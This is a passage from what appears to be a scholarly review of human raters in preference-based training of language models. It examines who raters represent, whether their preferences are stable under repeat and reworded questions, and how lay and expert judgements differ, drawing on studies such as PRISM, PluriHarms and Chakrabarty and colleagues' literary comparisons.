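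### How developers mix the roles

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they favoured candidates whose rankings matched their own. But they also asked candidates how well they could recognise speech that would offend different groups, which suggests they wanted evidence from people who might notice what the researchers would miss. Coyne calls this kind of conflict self-defeat and considers it minor here. There may be no conflict, though, given an exception Coyne himself allows. If the designers wanted to catch whatever the affected groups would find offensive, they needed stand-ins who could recognise it.

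He classifies Anthropic's 2022 work as evidence, because the company let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. That classification fits the company's stated aim better than it fits the people it hired. Ratings from a small group picked for good writing are weak evidence about medicine or law, and equally weak evidence about what the public thinks.

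Coyne's clearest example of authority is jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022. Their system models each rater separately and lets the user decide which groups determine the verdict, and in what proportions. This makes the choice of raters explicit, but a developer can choose a jury that gives the result it wants.

Vague instructions can lead raters to play different roles within a single dataset. OpenAI told its contractors to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One contractor could judge harm by the company's standards, another by their own, and another by their neighbours'. Coyne calls the result fragmentation and suggests it may partly explain why raters so often disagree, though he does not test this.

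Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often raters' choices depart from written principles. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair better followed each of 21 principles, such as avoiding racism. Among pairs where at least one principle favoured one answer and none favoured the other, human raters still chose the answer that no principle favoured 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4% of the time in a safety dataset from Peking University.

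Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary. That is fair if the raters were standing in for designers who held these principles, but Anthropic had asked its workers to use their own judgement. Some of the disagreement may also come from how GPT-4o interprets the principles. When GPT-4o was used as a rater to choose between the answers, its choices went against its own interpretation less than 1% of the time, so the method favours raters whose judgements resemble GPT-4o's.

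Companies can also describe these roles misleadingly. If a company says that experts or the public decided what its chatbot should say, but it chose the raters because they agreed with its staff, it appears to share responsibility for any harm while keeping control. Coyne suggests calling this "responsibility laundering".

### Whether paid raters can represent anyone

Coyne agrees that an individual rater has no authority over what a chatbot tells millions of people, but he thinks a group could acquire some if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer consents to be bound by it. Because nobody elected the raters, their claim to authority depends entirely on how the developer chose them.

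Existing groups of paid raters are far from representative. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, cite OpenAI's small survey of its InstructGPT contractors. Of those who answered, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35 and none were 65 or over. It is hard to name a population this group represents. Fleisig and colleagues note that even American workers on Mechanical Turk are younger and more often white than Americans in general. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, report a complaint about the "tyranny of the crowd worker", meaning that a few raters, or whoever writes their guidelines, set the standard for everyone else.

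Raters depend on the developer, which sets their questions and can dismiss them. This is a bigger difficulty than payment, which doesn't disqualify them, since legislators and many jurors are also paid. Coyne replies that companies could create independent bodies and leave them alone, as governments do with agencies. They could, but a company that removes raters for disagreeing with its staff has not done so. The votes of today's paid raters can extend a company's judgement or provide evidence, but they don't bind anyone.

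Collective Constitutional AI is a more promising arrangement. A group chosen to be representative writes the principles, and an AI model applies them to answers. The members can decide how cautious a chatbot should be with medical questions without knowing whether a particular answer about ibuprofen is right.

Some philosophers would want such a group to be more than representative. Coyne cites David Estlund's comparison of political representatives to juries, whose verdicts people have reason to accept because the jurors were randomly chosen and because juries tend to find the truth. If a group's authority depends partly on tending to be right, knowledge matters in this role too. Raters usually see only the two answers, without the kind of evidence a jury hears before it votes.

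### Varied perspectives as a source of knowledge

González Barman, Lohse and de Regt argue that a wide mix of raters produces better knowledge, as well as being fairer. They draw on philosophers of science who hold that people's social positions affect what they notice and that comparing viewpoints exposes errors. In one of their examples, primatologists explained primate hierarchies mainly by the behaviour of males, and this bias became apparent only when more women entered the field and drew attention to the active role of females. If a science can have such a bias, a uniform group of raters could easily share one about what harms people.

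These philosophers concede that accuracy may suffer if the people giving feedback lack expertise in the subject. They cite a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, and ask whether feedback from a more varied body of users contributed. They have no evidence that it did, and other changes to the model could explain the drop. But the concern doesn't depend on this example, because recruiting raters from more countries doesn't add knowledge of pharmacology if none of them has any. The philosophers recommend trying systems that give more weight to raters with relevant expertise, which would add subject knowledge to the feedback on factual questions.

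Fazelpour and Fleisher raise a more damaging objection to simply recruiting a wider range of people. Diverse groups do better partly because their members bring different knowledge and partly because they expect disagreement, so they prepare better and ask each other for reasons. For instance, groups that disagree do better on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle that many people get wrong on their own. Raters usually work alone and never see one another's reasons. If one rater notices that an answer would let someone identify a patient by combining it with another dataset, the others cannot learn this from her, and her warning is lost when they outvote her. Fazelpour and Fleisher propose asking raters to justify their verdicts and letting them respond to people who disagree. This would cost more per vote, and Fazelpour and Fleisher expect little benefit from diversity on routine tasks.

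### Lived experience as expertise

Automatic filters have disproportionately labelled posts in African American English as toxic. Raters unfamiliar with the dialect can misread a harmless post, and if they are the majority, they outvote the raters who understand it. Cases like this motivate perspectivism, the view that disagreement between raters is often information worth keeping.

Fleisig and colleagues argue that developers confuse two meanings of "bias". A rater whose scores are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced. She may know more than the others about what she is reading, in which case the average reflects a prejudice. They want developers to count lived experience as a form of expertise. But they say it would be unreasonable to use raters without medical training for a task that requires medical knowledge. For questions about a community's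 norms, they would count every member's view.

Expertise depends on the task. Someone who has taken blood-pressure tablets for ten years can be an expert on which warnings patients ignore but a lay rater on how ibuprofen affects the kidneys.

It is difficult to identify who has the relevant experience. Standpoint theory, the branch of feminist philosophy behind much of this thinking, does not support recruiting by demographic group, though developers are tempted to do so. Fazelpour and Fleisher explain that people achieve a standpoint by reflecting with others on their situation and resisting oppression. Many members of a group never do this, and outsiders sometimes can. A developer that treats every member as an authority on the group's oppression stereotypes them and becomes falsely confident that it has included the right knowledge.

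Evidence on disagreement among raters supports the same conclusion. Fleisig and colleagues cite research on hate speech in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation, each taken alone, did not predict well how raters would differ. In their own earlier study, race was an important predictor, but so were raters' social media use and their opinion on whether toxic content is a problem.

Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with community leaders and advocacy groups, which are more likely to include people with the relevant standpoint. But the developer still has to decide which leaders are knowledgeable, a problem much like that of Goldman's novice choosing between experts.

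### Users as the authority on what helps them

Another view is that none of this matters much for everyday use, because the person who asked the question knows best whether the answer helped. Arzberger and colleagues give this view some support by arguing that what people value, and how they rank their values, depends on their culture, experiences and circumstances at the time. If one user with a headache wants a single sentence and another is anxious and wants every risk explained, a panel of experts can't tell from the text alone which of them is asking.

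This is convincing about what users want, but they can still be wrong about whether an answer provides it. Someone who wants safe pain relief and votes for answer A has chosen the wrong answer for that goal. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt warn that raters may prefer concise, simple explanations to scientifically adequate ones, and may mark down an honest "I don't know", which encourages invented answers. Tailoring answers to each user does not solve this. Fleisig and colleagues observe that tailoring is useful when students need a scientific explanation at different levels, but can also reinforce misinformation a user already believes. Users also have no special authority over harm to other people.

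The view also doesn't support relying on most paid raters. A crowdworker rating answers to someone else's question about ibuprofen isn't in that person's situation and has to guess what would help. Even actual users may not have worked out what matters to them. Arzberger and colleagues argue that people often need guided reflection or discussion to become aware of their values, which a chatbot's thumbs-up button doesn't provide.

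### Splitting the question

Coyne recommends that developers rate separate qualities in separate ways instead of asking for one overall verdict. "Helpful", for example, covers correctness, coherence, complexity and length. He would generally leave tone to the designers, who have a legitimate interest in how their product sounds, and would consult community standards about offensiveness. He would refer some politically charged decisions to a representative public, even when they involve a fact. For example, he thinks the public deserves a say in whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 American presidential election or decline to discuss it.

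He recommends treating votes on the accuracy of medication advice as evidence about facts, partly because the designers know no more about medication than their raters do. That is a reason for designers not to overrule the raters, but it doesn't make the raters reliable. His own rule for choosing raters implies that pharmacists or doctors should rate this advice for accuracy.

Under this scheme, a pharmacist would check the ibuprofen answers' claim about kidneys, the company would decide how warm the reply should sound, and users would say whether they could follow it. Coyne acknowledges that separate ratings take more computing, but cites research in which they produced better results than overall ratings. Separate ratings also don't settle how much accuracy to give up for a friendlier answer. Coyne replies that a single vote has the same problem, because an overall score already weights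 the qualities against each other. When raters click once per pair, those weights depend on how much warmth, layout and accuracy happened to sway them.

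## Repeat and rewording tests of raters' preferences

The simplest way to test whether a rater holds a settled view is to ask the same question again. If someone prefers answer B about ibuprofen today and answer A next week, having learned nothing in between, neither vote is strong evidence of what that person thinks. Researchers can also reword the question and see whether the reply changes. Political scientists and psychologists were running both kinds of test decades before developers trained chatbots on preference votes, and they found a good deal of instability in people's answers.

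### Opinions that people form while answering

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the same people's answers to the same policy questions at different times. For many respondents on many issues, the correlation between earlier and later answers was close to zero. These replies became known as non-attitudes because the people giving them held no view on the question. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and says that people answer anyway because they want to be cooperative and don't want to look ignorant. Well-informed people also do this on questions they have never considered.

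In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported a different kind of instability. People would choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had turned down. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question draws their attention to. In a model proposed by the political scientist John Zaller, people hold conflicting considerations and answer from the few that come to mind. A rater who likes both brevity and caution might vote for the short answer after reading ten long ones, and for the cautious answer after reading a news story about kidney failure.

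The difference matters to a developer because no amount of processing can extract information about a rater's values from a non-attitude. A constructed preference does contain some, but it also depends on how the question is worded and when it is asked. If Zaller is right, a person whose single answers are unreliable can still have a stable mixture of considerations, which would show up over many answers.

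### Searching two datasets for repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both problems in existing data on AI. Their main source was PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They wrote their own prompts, saw answers from up to four models to the first prompt in each conversation, and scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each score as a number from 1 to 100, which it hid from participants. The other source was PluriHarms, in which 100 raters scored the harmfulness of prompts rather than answers on a 100-point scale.

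Ghafouri and colleagues found near-repeats with software that converts each prompt into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are, with 1 meaning identical. They required a similarity of 0.9 in PRISM but accepted 0.7 in PluriHarms, because nobody there had rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if one rater's two scores were at least 15 points apart, more than about one standard deviation of the shifts they saw within raters.

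| Pool | Pairs compared | At least 15 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, main analysis | 683 | 136 (19.9%) |
| PRISM, wider pool in the appendix | 43,933 | 24,138 (54.9%) |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) |

These percentages include cases in which raters did not contradict themselves. The appendix shows that only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs involved identical answers. In the other 71, the answers differed, so raters could reasonably score them differently.

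PluriHarms has a similar problem. Its 673 comparisons come from just seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four of the seven pairs differed in ways that ought to change the score. For example, one prompt about winning a child's trust online concerned children under 12, and its partner concerned teenagers. By the appendix's definitions, in 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" comparisons the rater scored the worse prompt as clearly more harmful.

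The appendix also reports that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs, nearly three times the overall rate of 19.9% in the main analysis. This median can't come from the main analysis, where only 103 raters, 26.6% of those tested, had even one inconsistent pair, so the median rater's rate was zero. It must come from the wider pool, which had a similar overall rate of 54.9%.

PRISM's opening turns could supply nearly all of that wider pool. Four answers to one prompt make six pairs, so 8,011 conversations would yield about 48,000 pairs, or somewhat fewer because some models failed to reply. If the pairs come from there, the 54.9% mostly represents people who scored two models' answers to the same question at least 15 points apart, which is an ordinary preference. This would also help explain why the inconsistency rate stays between 54% and 55% as the required similarity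 between prompts rises from 0.6 to 1. Ghafouri and colleagues present that stability as a sign of robustness, but if the rate measured unstable opinions, one would expect it to fall as the prompts became more alike.

### Forty-four exact repeats

Excluding the looser matches leaves a much better test. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same rater scored the same model's identical answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The gap averaged 35 points. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a correct explanation of geocaching rules at both 89 and 15.

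The researchers sorted the cases by hand:

- They classed 25 as non-attitudes, including both examples above, because they could think of no preference that would explain the scores.
- They classed 14 as constructed preferences. A noncommittal reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same rater, who could reasonably have seen it as balanced or as evasive.
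- Four looked like confusion about the task. In one, the model had merely repeated the prompt, and the rater scored this failure at 1 and at 47.
- In the last case, they thought the rater had a real but unsettled view about whether a chatbot should agree with a political statement.

This shows that some raters sometimes give meaningless scores, but not how often. The researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so "57% non-attitudes" means 57% of the contradictions they found. They say the cases can't supply a base rate, which would require knowing how many exact repeats got similar scores.

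The classification is also the researchers' own interpretation. They coded each case for the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether the criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it. They report that all 18 generic exchanges were non-attitudes, while none of the 18 subjective, value-laden or task-based ones were. This division partly results from the coding itself, since the type of content and the plausibility of a preference both went into the classification.

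PRISM scores may also be relative to the other answers shown. A rater might give a greeting 100 beside three clumsy ones and 50 beside three better ones. Someone who scores this way can give the same answer very different numbers while still ranking answers consistently, and most reward models learn from the rankings. Kirk and colleagues, who built PRISM, acknowledge that the slider adds noise within a single person's scores because it takes more thought than a simple choice.

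Some of the repeats that Ghafouri and colleagues treat as separate occasions may have come from a single turn of one conversation. After the opening turn, PRISM raters scored two answers from the same model to the same message, and a model can produce the same short reply twice. One rater gave 100 and 50 to identical replies to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice." The replies mentioned tips about investing, so this exchange is very unlikely to have occurred word for word in two conversations. The rater may have moved one slider and ignored the other. Four of the nine PRISM cases printed in the paper include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale. Such scores would still be bad data, but they would result from the interface and would be little evidence of whether the rater had a view.

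### The same request in other words

PluriHarms offers a cleaner test of wording because Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the two prompts in three of its seven pairs made the same request. For those pairs, 70.8% of raters' scores were within 15 points of each other, 12.5% were 16 to 30 points apart, and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart.

Raters' consistency varied across the three pairs. Only 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart to two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, but nearly everyone scored both close to zero, which left little room to differ. The figure was 22.2% for two questions about finding security flaws in an app, and 24.2% for two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one rater scored 100 and 0.

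The app questions had almost equal mean scores, 48.2 and 49.3, so the swings in individual ratings cancelled out. The reactor requests, however, averaged 79.6 and 64.7. The wording caused this 15-point gap, and recruiting more raters of the same kind would not remove it.

Whether the reactor requests seem equivalent depends on what the reader knows. One was about ignoring alarms, which sounds dangerous to anybody. The other was about maximising power output, which could sound like routine engineering to someone who doesn't know how operators control a reactor. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest elsewhere in the paper that raters may lack the expertise to assess technical prompts like these. If so, a rewording test can detect ignorance as well as indecision, because a person who understands both versions will notice that they are equivalent. Two technical pairs are too few to establish this,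 but a developer could easily try the same test on medical answers.

On the four pairs that did differ in seriousness, 7.9% of comparisons reversed the expected order by more than 15 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues call such reversals non-attitudes but acknowledge that a rater may have misread the scale. They also ran a small survey of their own, in which two of the 15 participants (about 13%) changed their ratings by at least 15 points between equivalent wordings.

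### Whether inconsistent raters change the result

Unstable scores are a serious problem for a developer only if they change the verdict. To test this, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated how much each rater's scores varied within each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided this by the variation expected in a random selection of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the theme makes no difference to how the person scores. Most raters averaged below 1, so the theme made some difference to their scores.

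Raters with lower ratios scored prompts 13 points higher for harm, on average, than raters with higher ratios. Removing the less consistent raters raised the average harm score and, according to the main text, flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts when five raters voted on each.

This result is weaker than it looks. The appendix reports that verdicts flipped on 17 prompts when only the more consistent raters voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent ones did. If the 18.6% is the sum of both groups, filtering out inconsistent raters flipped only about 11% of verdicts. Any way of halving the pool would flip some close verdicts, so it would be useful to compare this figure with the share flipped by a random half of the raters.

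The ratio is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency. Suppose a privacy theme includes one question about executives' degrees and another about a child's school records. A rater who scores the first at 5 and the second at 80 is distinguishing well between them, but the gap raises the ratio. A rater who gives every prompt on the theme 90 gets a low ratio and a high average, which may explain part of the link between consistency and harshness. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by this measure would produce a better reward model.

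### Inattention and noise

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistent ratings. PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks, and those who remained told clear cases apart, yet some still changed their ratings by 100 points between equivalent prompts. Careless raters should have done badly on the clear cases too. They make a similar argument about PRISM, where trivial exchanges produced non-attitudes and value-laden ones produced constructed preferences.

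The reply is fairly convincing for PluriHarms, since lapses of attention would not obviously cluster on the two technical pairs. It is weak for PRISM, where the pattern depends on the researchers' coding. In any case, attention is a matter of degree, and a rater can pass every check and still skim the fifteenth response to "Hello", which may contain nothing worth reading closely.

Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic to the argument that reward models already allow for noise and that better statistical models could deal with whatever is left. But they argue that standard methods assume random errors, whereas errors caused by wording or task design skew ratings in a particular direction, so a model has to represent them explicitly. Their data contain both kinds of error. A standard noise model could handle the app questions, but it would treat the 15-point shift on the reactor requests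 as a real difference in harm.

### Signs of a stable view

The strongest evidence that raters' scores are more than noise comes from the PRISM raters. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought 530 of them back in September 2025, almost two years after the first round. Each person talked to four versions of a language model without knowing which was which. One was the standard version. The researchers had trained another on everybody's 2023 scores, and a third on those scores with an adjustment for the individual rater. They gave the fourth a written description of the rater.

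People saw one answer from each model and chose the individually adjusted model 31.8% of the time and the one trained on pooled scores 28.5% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the standard version. If the 2023 scores had been mostly non-attitudes, training on them should not have produced models that the same people preferred two years later.

The raters' preference was stable, but much of it was for longer replies, and length has little to do with whether an answer is right. Both trained models wrote longer replies, and each extra 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being chosen by 1.57. When Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, the pooled model's advantage shrank sharply, though the individually adjusted model kept a significant lead over the standard version.

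The individual adjustment raised people's ratings by only 1.5 points out of 100 and made no significant difference to how they ranked the models after a full conversation. This could be because raters mostly share the same tastes, or because individual scores are too noisy to reveal much about one person.

The follow-up also checked consistency by having people both rate and rank the same four conversations in one session. The model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. Agreement was well short of perfect, even though people answered the two questions minutes apart.

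Raters looked far more consistent when the researchers showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave. About 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This test is easy to pass, because agreeing with one's own words takes little effort. Also, in the original PRISM data, what people said they valued was only weakly related to how they judged actual answers.

In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) found stable differences between individuals in another task. Four people judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each decision. A statistical classifier identified which of the four had written a single judgement and its explanation 57.3% of the time, against 25% by chance, and was right 96.4% of the time when given the average of 50.

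Zaller's model would predict this pattern, in which habits that are hard to see in one answer become obvious across fifty. But the classifier could also use writing style, since one of the four wrote longer explanations and another used more words like "might". A person can have a recognisable way of explaining things without having settled opinions. The study also did not involve voting on AI answers.

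### Items, raters or the form of the question

A rater's verdict may change because the item is difficult, the rater is erratic or the researcher asked in a different way. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tried to separate these causes. They had 33 computer science students use two formats to judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 dataset. In one, the students scored each answer from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers and picked one or neither. Each student judged the same items in both formats, at different times and in a different order.

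Each student's verdicts in the two formats matched exactly 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. Different students who used the pairwise format matched 59% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. By these measures, students who switched formats agreed with their own earlier verdicts only slightly more than with a classmate's. Most mismatches were mild. In 88% of cases, the two verdicts matched or at least one of them was "no preference". The other 12% were outright reversals, like those Lichtenstein and Slovic found with gambles.

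The items on which two students disagreed strongly overlapped by only about a quarter between the scoring and pairwise formats, so Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the format than on the item. But only two students judged each item, and with so few, the list of disputed items would change from one round to the next by chance alone. The results still support the more modest conclusion that a score and a choice are related but don't measure quite the same thing, and the pairwise format that most developers use was no more reliable than scoring.

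Ghafouri and colleagues looked for erratic raters and did not find them. Age, education, income and politics explained almost none of the variation in the study's inconsistency ratio, and themes mattered more than individuals. This partly defends lay raters, because it suggests that no identifiable group is spoiling the data. It also means that a developer can't solve the problem by recruiting only raters with degrees.

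### Consistent and wrong

A rater can pass all of these tests without knowing anything about the subject. For example, the visitor who reliably prefers the more reassuring answer about ibuprofen would pass. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency is necessary for a valid preference but not sufficient. They give the example of one rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both are consistent, but a developer who averages their votes is combining answers to two different questions.

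Competent raters can also fail a repeat test. If two answers about ibuprofen are equally good, a pharmacist who has to pick one may pick differently next week. None of these studies gave specialists the same repeat tests on questions in their own field, so the instability they found can't be attributed to a lack of expertise.

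## Lay and expert raters judging the same work

To find out what training adds to raters' judgement, researchers have to show the same work to people with and without training and compare their verdicts. Asking lay raters the same question twice measures only their consistency. The largest recent comparison of trained and untrained raters, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), collected 10,920 verdicts on pairs of short literary passages. In each pair, a trained writer wrote one passage and an AI model wrote the other, and readers weren't told which was which.

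The experts were 28 writers, 27 of whom held or were working towards a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American degree in creative writing. The other had a PhD in English. The researchers recruited 516 lay readers on Prolific, all college graduates without special training in writing or literary analysis.

Both passages in a pair imitated the same well-known author, such as Margaret Atwood or Haruki Murakami. The writers and the models worked from the same brief, which contained 20 samples of the author's prose, a description of the style and a summary of what the passage should be about. At first the models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024) had only this brief. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors, making a separate version for each. In one task, readers chose the better-written passage. In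 another, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the imitation that captured the style better.

### What the odds ratios mean

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a passage wins 58% of the time, its odds are 0.58 / 0.42, or 1.38, and the other passage's odds are 0.42 / 0.58, or 0.72. Dividing 1.38 by 0.72 gives an odds ratio of 1.9. Here, a ratio above 1 means that readers preferred the AI passage, a ratio below 1 means that they preferred the human one, and a ratio of 1 means that they had no preference.

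| Question | AI text | Readers | Odds ratio | Chose the AI text | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better written | Prompted | Expert | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| Better written | Prompted | Lay | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Better written | Fine-tuned | Expert | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Better written | Fine-tuned | Lay | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Closer in style | Prompted | Expert | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 |
| Closer in style | Prompted | Lay | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
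| Closer in style | Fine-tuned | Expert | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| Closer in style | Fine-tuned | Lay | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

The percentages for prompted text are converted from the odds ratios, and the researchers report the other percentages. Percentages are easier to read because an odds ratio of this kind makes a preference look larger than it is. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe odds ratios of 0.16 and 0.13 as six- to eight-fold preferences for human writing, but experts chose the human passage less than three times as often as the AI one.

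When the AI was prompted but not fine-tuned, experts judged the human passage to be better written nearly three-quarters of the time, while lay readers leaned towards the AI passage. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passage, lay readers by a wider margin.

A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports a larger figure for the same 28 experts, who preferred human writing to prompted AI text in 82.7% of cases. That figure counts the majority verdicts of three-person panels, which are more lopsided than individual choices. If three people each independently choose the human passage 73.5% of the time, the majority will choose it about 83% of the time. The two figures therefore describe the same preference, and the companion paper isn't an independent replication.

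### Different tastes or less discernment

Chakrabarty and colleagues favour the explanation that the lay readers could tell good prose from bad but wanted something else from it, rather than that they could not tell the difference. They call the lay verdicts "a distinct preference pattern rather than mere noise".

Lay readers preferred the AI passage 57% of the time, which is too far from an even split to be chance in a sample of this size. But beyond this slight group preference, they hardly agreed about particular pairs. A kappa of 0.08 means that two lay readers picked the same passage about 55% of the time, compared with roughly three-quarters of the time for two experts.

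Chakrabarty and colleagues expected low agreement because tastes differ. But kappa would also be low if people chose almost at random on most pairs, and only a repeat test could distinguish the two explanations.

The question about style is a better test of discernment because readers had the original passage in front of them and could answer without liking any of the three texts. With prompted text, experts chose the human imitation 71% of the time and lay readers split evenly. With fine-tuned text, both groups chose the AI by a wide margin and lay readers' agreement rose to 0.26. So lay readers seem to have noticed a large difference in resemblance but missed a smaller one. Nobody has an independent measure of how closely a passage resembles Atwood, but training on all of an author's books is unlikely to make the imitation worse.

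Pangram is a program that scores how likely it is that a machine wrote a text. Among the prompted passages, experts were much less likely to choose those with high Pangram scores, while lay readers were not. The density of clichés accounted for only 16.4% of this effect on experts. The experts were responding to something in machine prose that lay readers either didn't notice or didn't mind.

Judges also had to explain their choices. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, the 131 lay judges mostly praised passages that flowed well, were well organised or were easy to follow. They called writing "moving" or "beautiful" without saying what made it so. Experts wrote longer explanations (126 words on average, against 79) and pointed to particular lines, images and shifts in the narrator's point of view. Two experts judging the same pair often identified the same flaw.

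One lay judge, reading an imitation of David Foster Wallace, asked, "Why are the sentences so unbearably long in Excerpt1?" Wallace was known for very long sentences, so the complaint is misplaced if the judge was asked which passage sounded more like him. But many people who know Wallace's work would sympathise with it if the judge was asked which passage was better written.

These explanations are weaker evidence than they look, because MFA students spend much of their time explaining what is wrong with one another's drafts and would write better explanations even if their choices were no better. Some of their reasons were also less refined than the summary suggests. Looking back, one expert said they had been "looking primarily for just readability", which is more or less what lay readers were doing.

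The comparison also doesn't separate training from effort. Experts earned $75 for judging the quality of ten pairs and $100 for judging the style of ten, while lay readers earned about $15 an hour. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a pair, but a pair could run to 900 words, which takes most adults three or four minutes to read. A lay reader could pass this check after skimming a few sentences from each passage. Skimming would favour whichever text was smoother on the surface, so skimming alone could produce some of the lay preference for AI prose.

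There is still a good case for taking the lay readers' ratings seriously. They did notice when the AI improved: their preference for its writing rose from 57% to 70% after fine-tuning, although the two figures aren't perfectly comparable because the fine-tuned passages covered only 30 of the 50 authors. They also resemble book buyers much more than MFA students do, and their taste isn't unique to Prolific participants. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers chose the AI passages 54% of the time.

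The experts may have agreed partly because they had trained in a small number of similar American programmes and learned to dislike the same things. A reader from another tradition might not share those dislikes. Another limitation is that the experts had written the human passages themselves, although nobody judged their own.

A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the experts and told them which passages were by AI. Several lost confidence in their judgement. One felt "pretty horrified" and had expected to be better at telling machine writing from human writing. The interviewers had sent each writer 15 unflattering examples, ten in which a judge had preferred AI prose to the writer's own and five in which the writer had chosen AI prose over a colleague's. But the experts could judge the quality of prose well without recognising that AI had written it. If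 the fine-tuned passages were better, the experts had judged them correctly and were wrong only about who could have written them.

### What each group looks for in a story

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to measure the difference in taste directly. They reanalysed five public datasets in which 101 readers had rated 1,471 stories by humans and machines, to find out which features of a story predicted each reader's ratings.

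The researchers computed 17 features for every story, such as average sentence length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty, range of topics and how much the emotional tone varied. They turned each reader's ratings into pairs in which one story had scored higher than the other, and trained a separate statistical model for each reader to predict which story scored higher from the differences in features. Each model produced a list of how much each feature contributed to its predictions. The researchers then used a computer to sort the 101 lists into two groups by similarity, without using any information about who the readers were.

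One group contained mostly lay readers, whose ratings depended more on sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading. The other contained mostly critics and professional writers, whose ratings depended more on range of topics, sentence rhythm, variety of rhetorical devices and emotional tone. Literature students were divided between the two.

Marco and colleagues conclude that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification, but their data don't adequately support this because lay readers and experts rated different stories. The main lay dataset compared synopses by ordinary writers with those of a small AI model, and readers preferred the AI 57.6% of the time. In one expert dataset, critics compared GPT-4 with the Spanish novelist Patricio Pron and preferred the AI 13.1% of the time. In another, the human stories came from *The New Yorker*, and experts preferred the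 AI in 2.2% of comparisons. Lay readers might well have preferred the stories by Pron and from *The New Yorker* too.

The lists of features could also differ because the groups read different stories. If every story in a dataset has a similar emotional tone, tone can't predict anyone's ratings, however much the readers care about it. The students' intermediate position is what one would expect if expertise affected the ratings, but the students also rated a different dataset from the other groups. The study by Chakrabarty and colleagues is better evidence on whether expertise matters, because both groups read the same passages.

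### Where lay raters match experts and where they don't

People disagree about whether literary quality has any standard, but a translator can check each sentence of a translation against the original. In 2021 Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google had professional translators mark and grade the errors in translations that crowdworkers had already scored. The professionals ranked human translations clearly above those of the best machines, while the crowdworkers' scores had put the two much closer together. Scores from some automatic measures agreed with the professionals' ratings better than the crowdworkers' scores did. The study was an early warning that researchers could mistakenly claim a system matched human experts because they had relied on non-expert raters.

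Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, found something similar in a field where most adults would consider themselves competent. The study used 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Three experts, a larger number of crowdworkers and several AI models answered 21 questions about how supportive the replies were, drawn from four existing or new sets.

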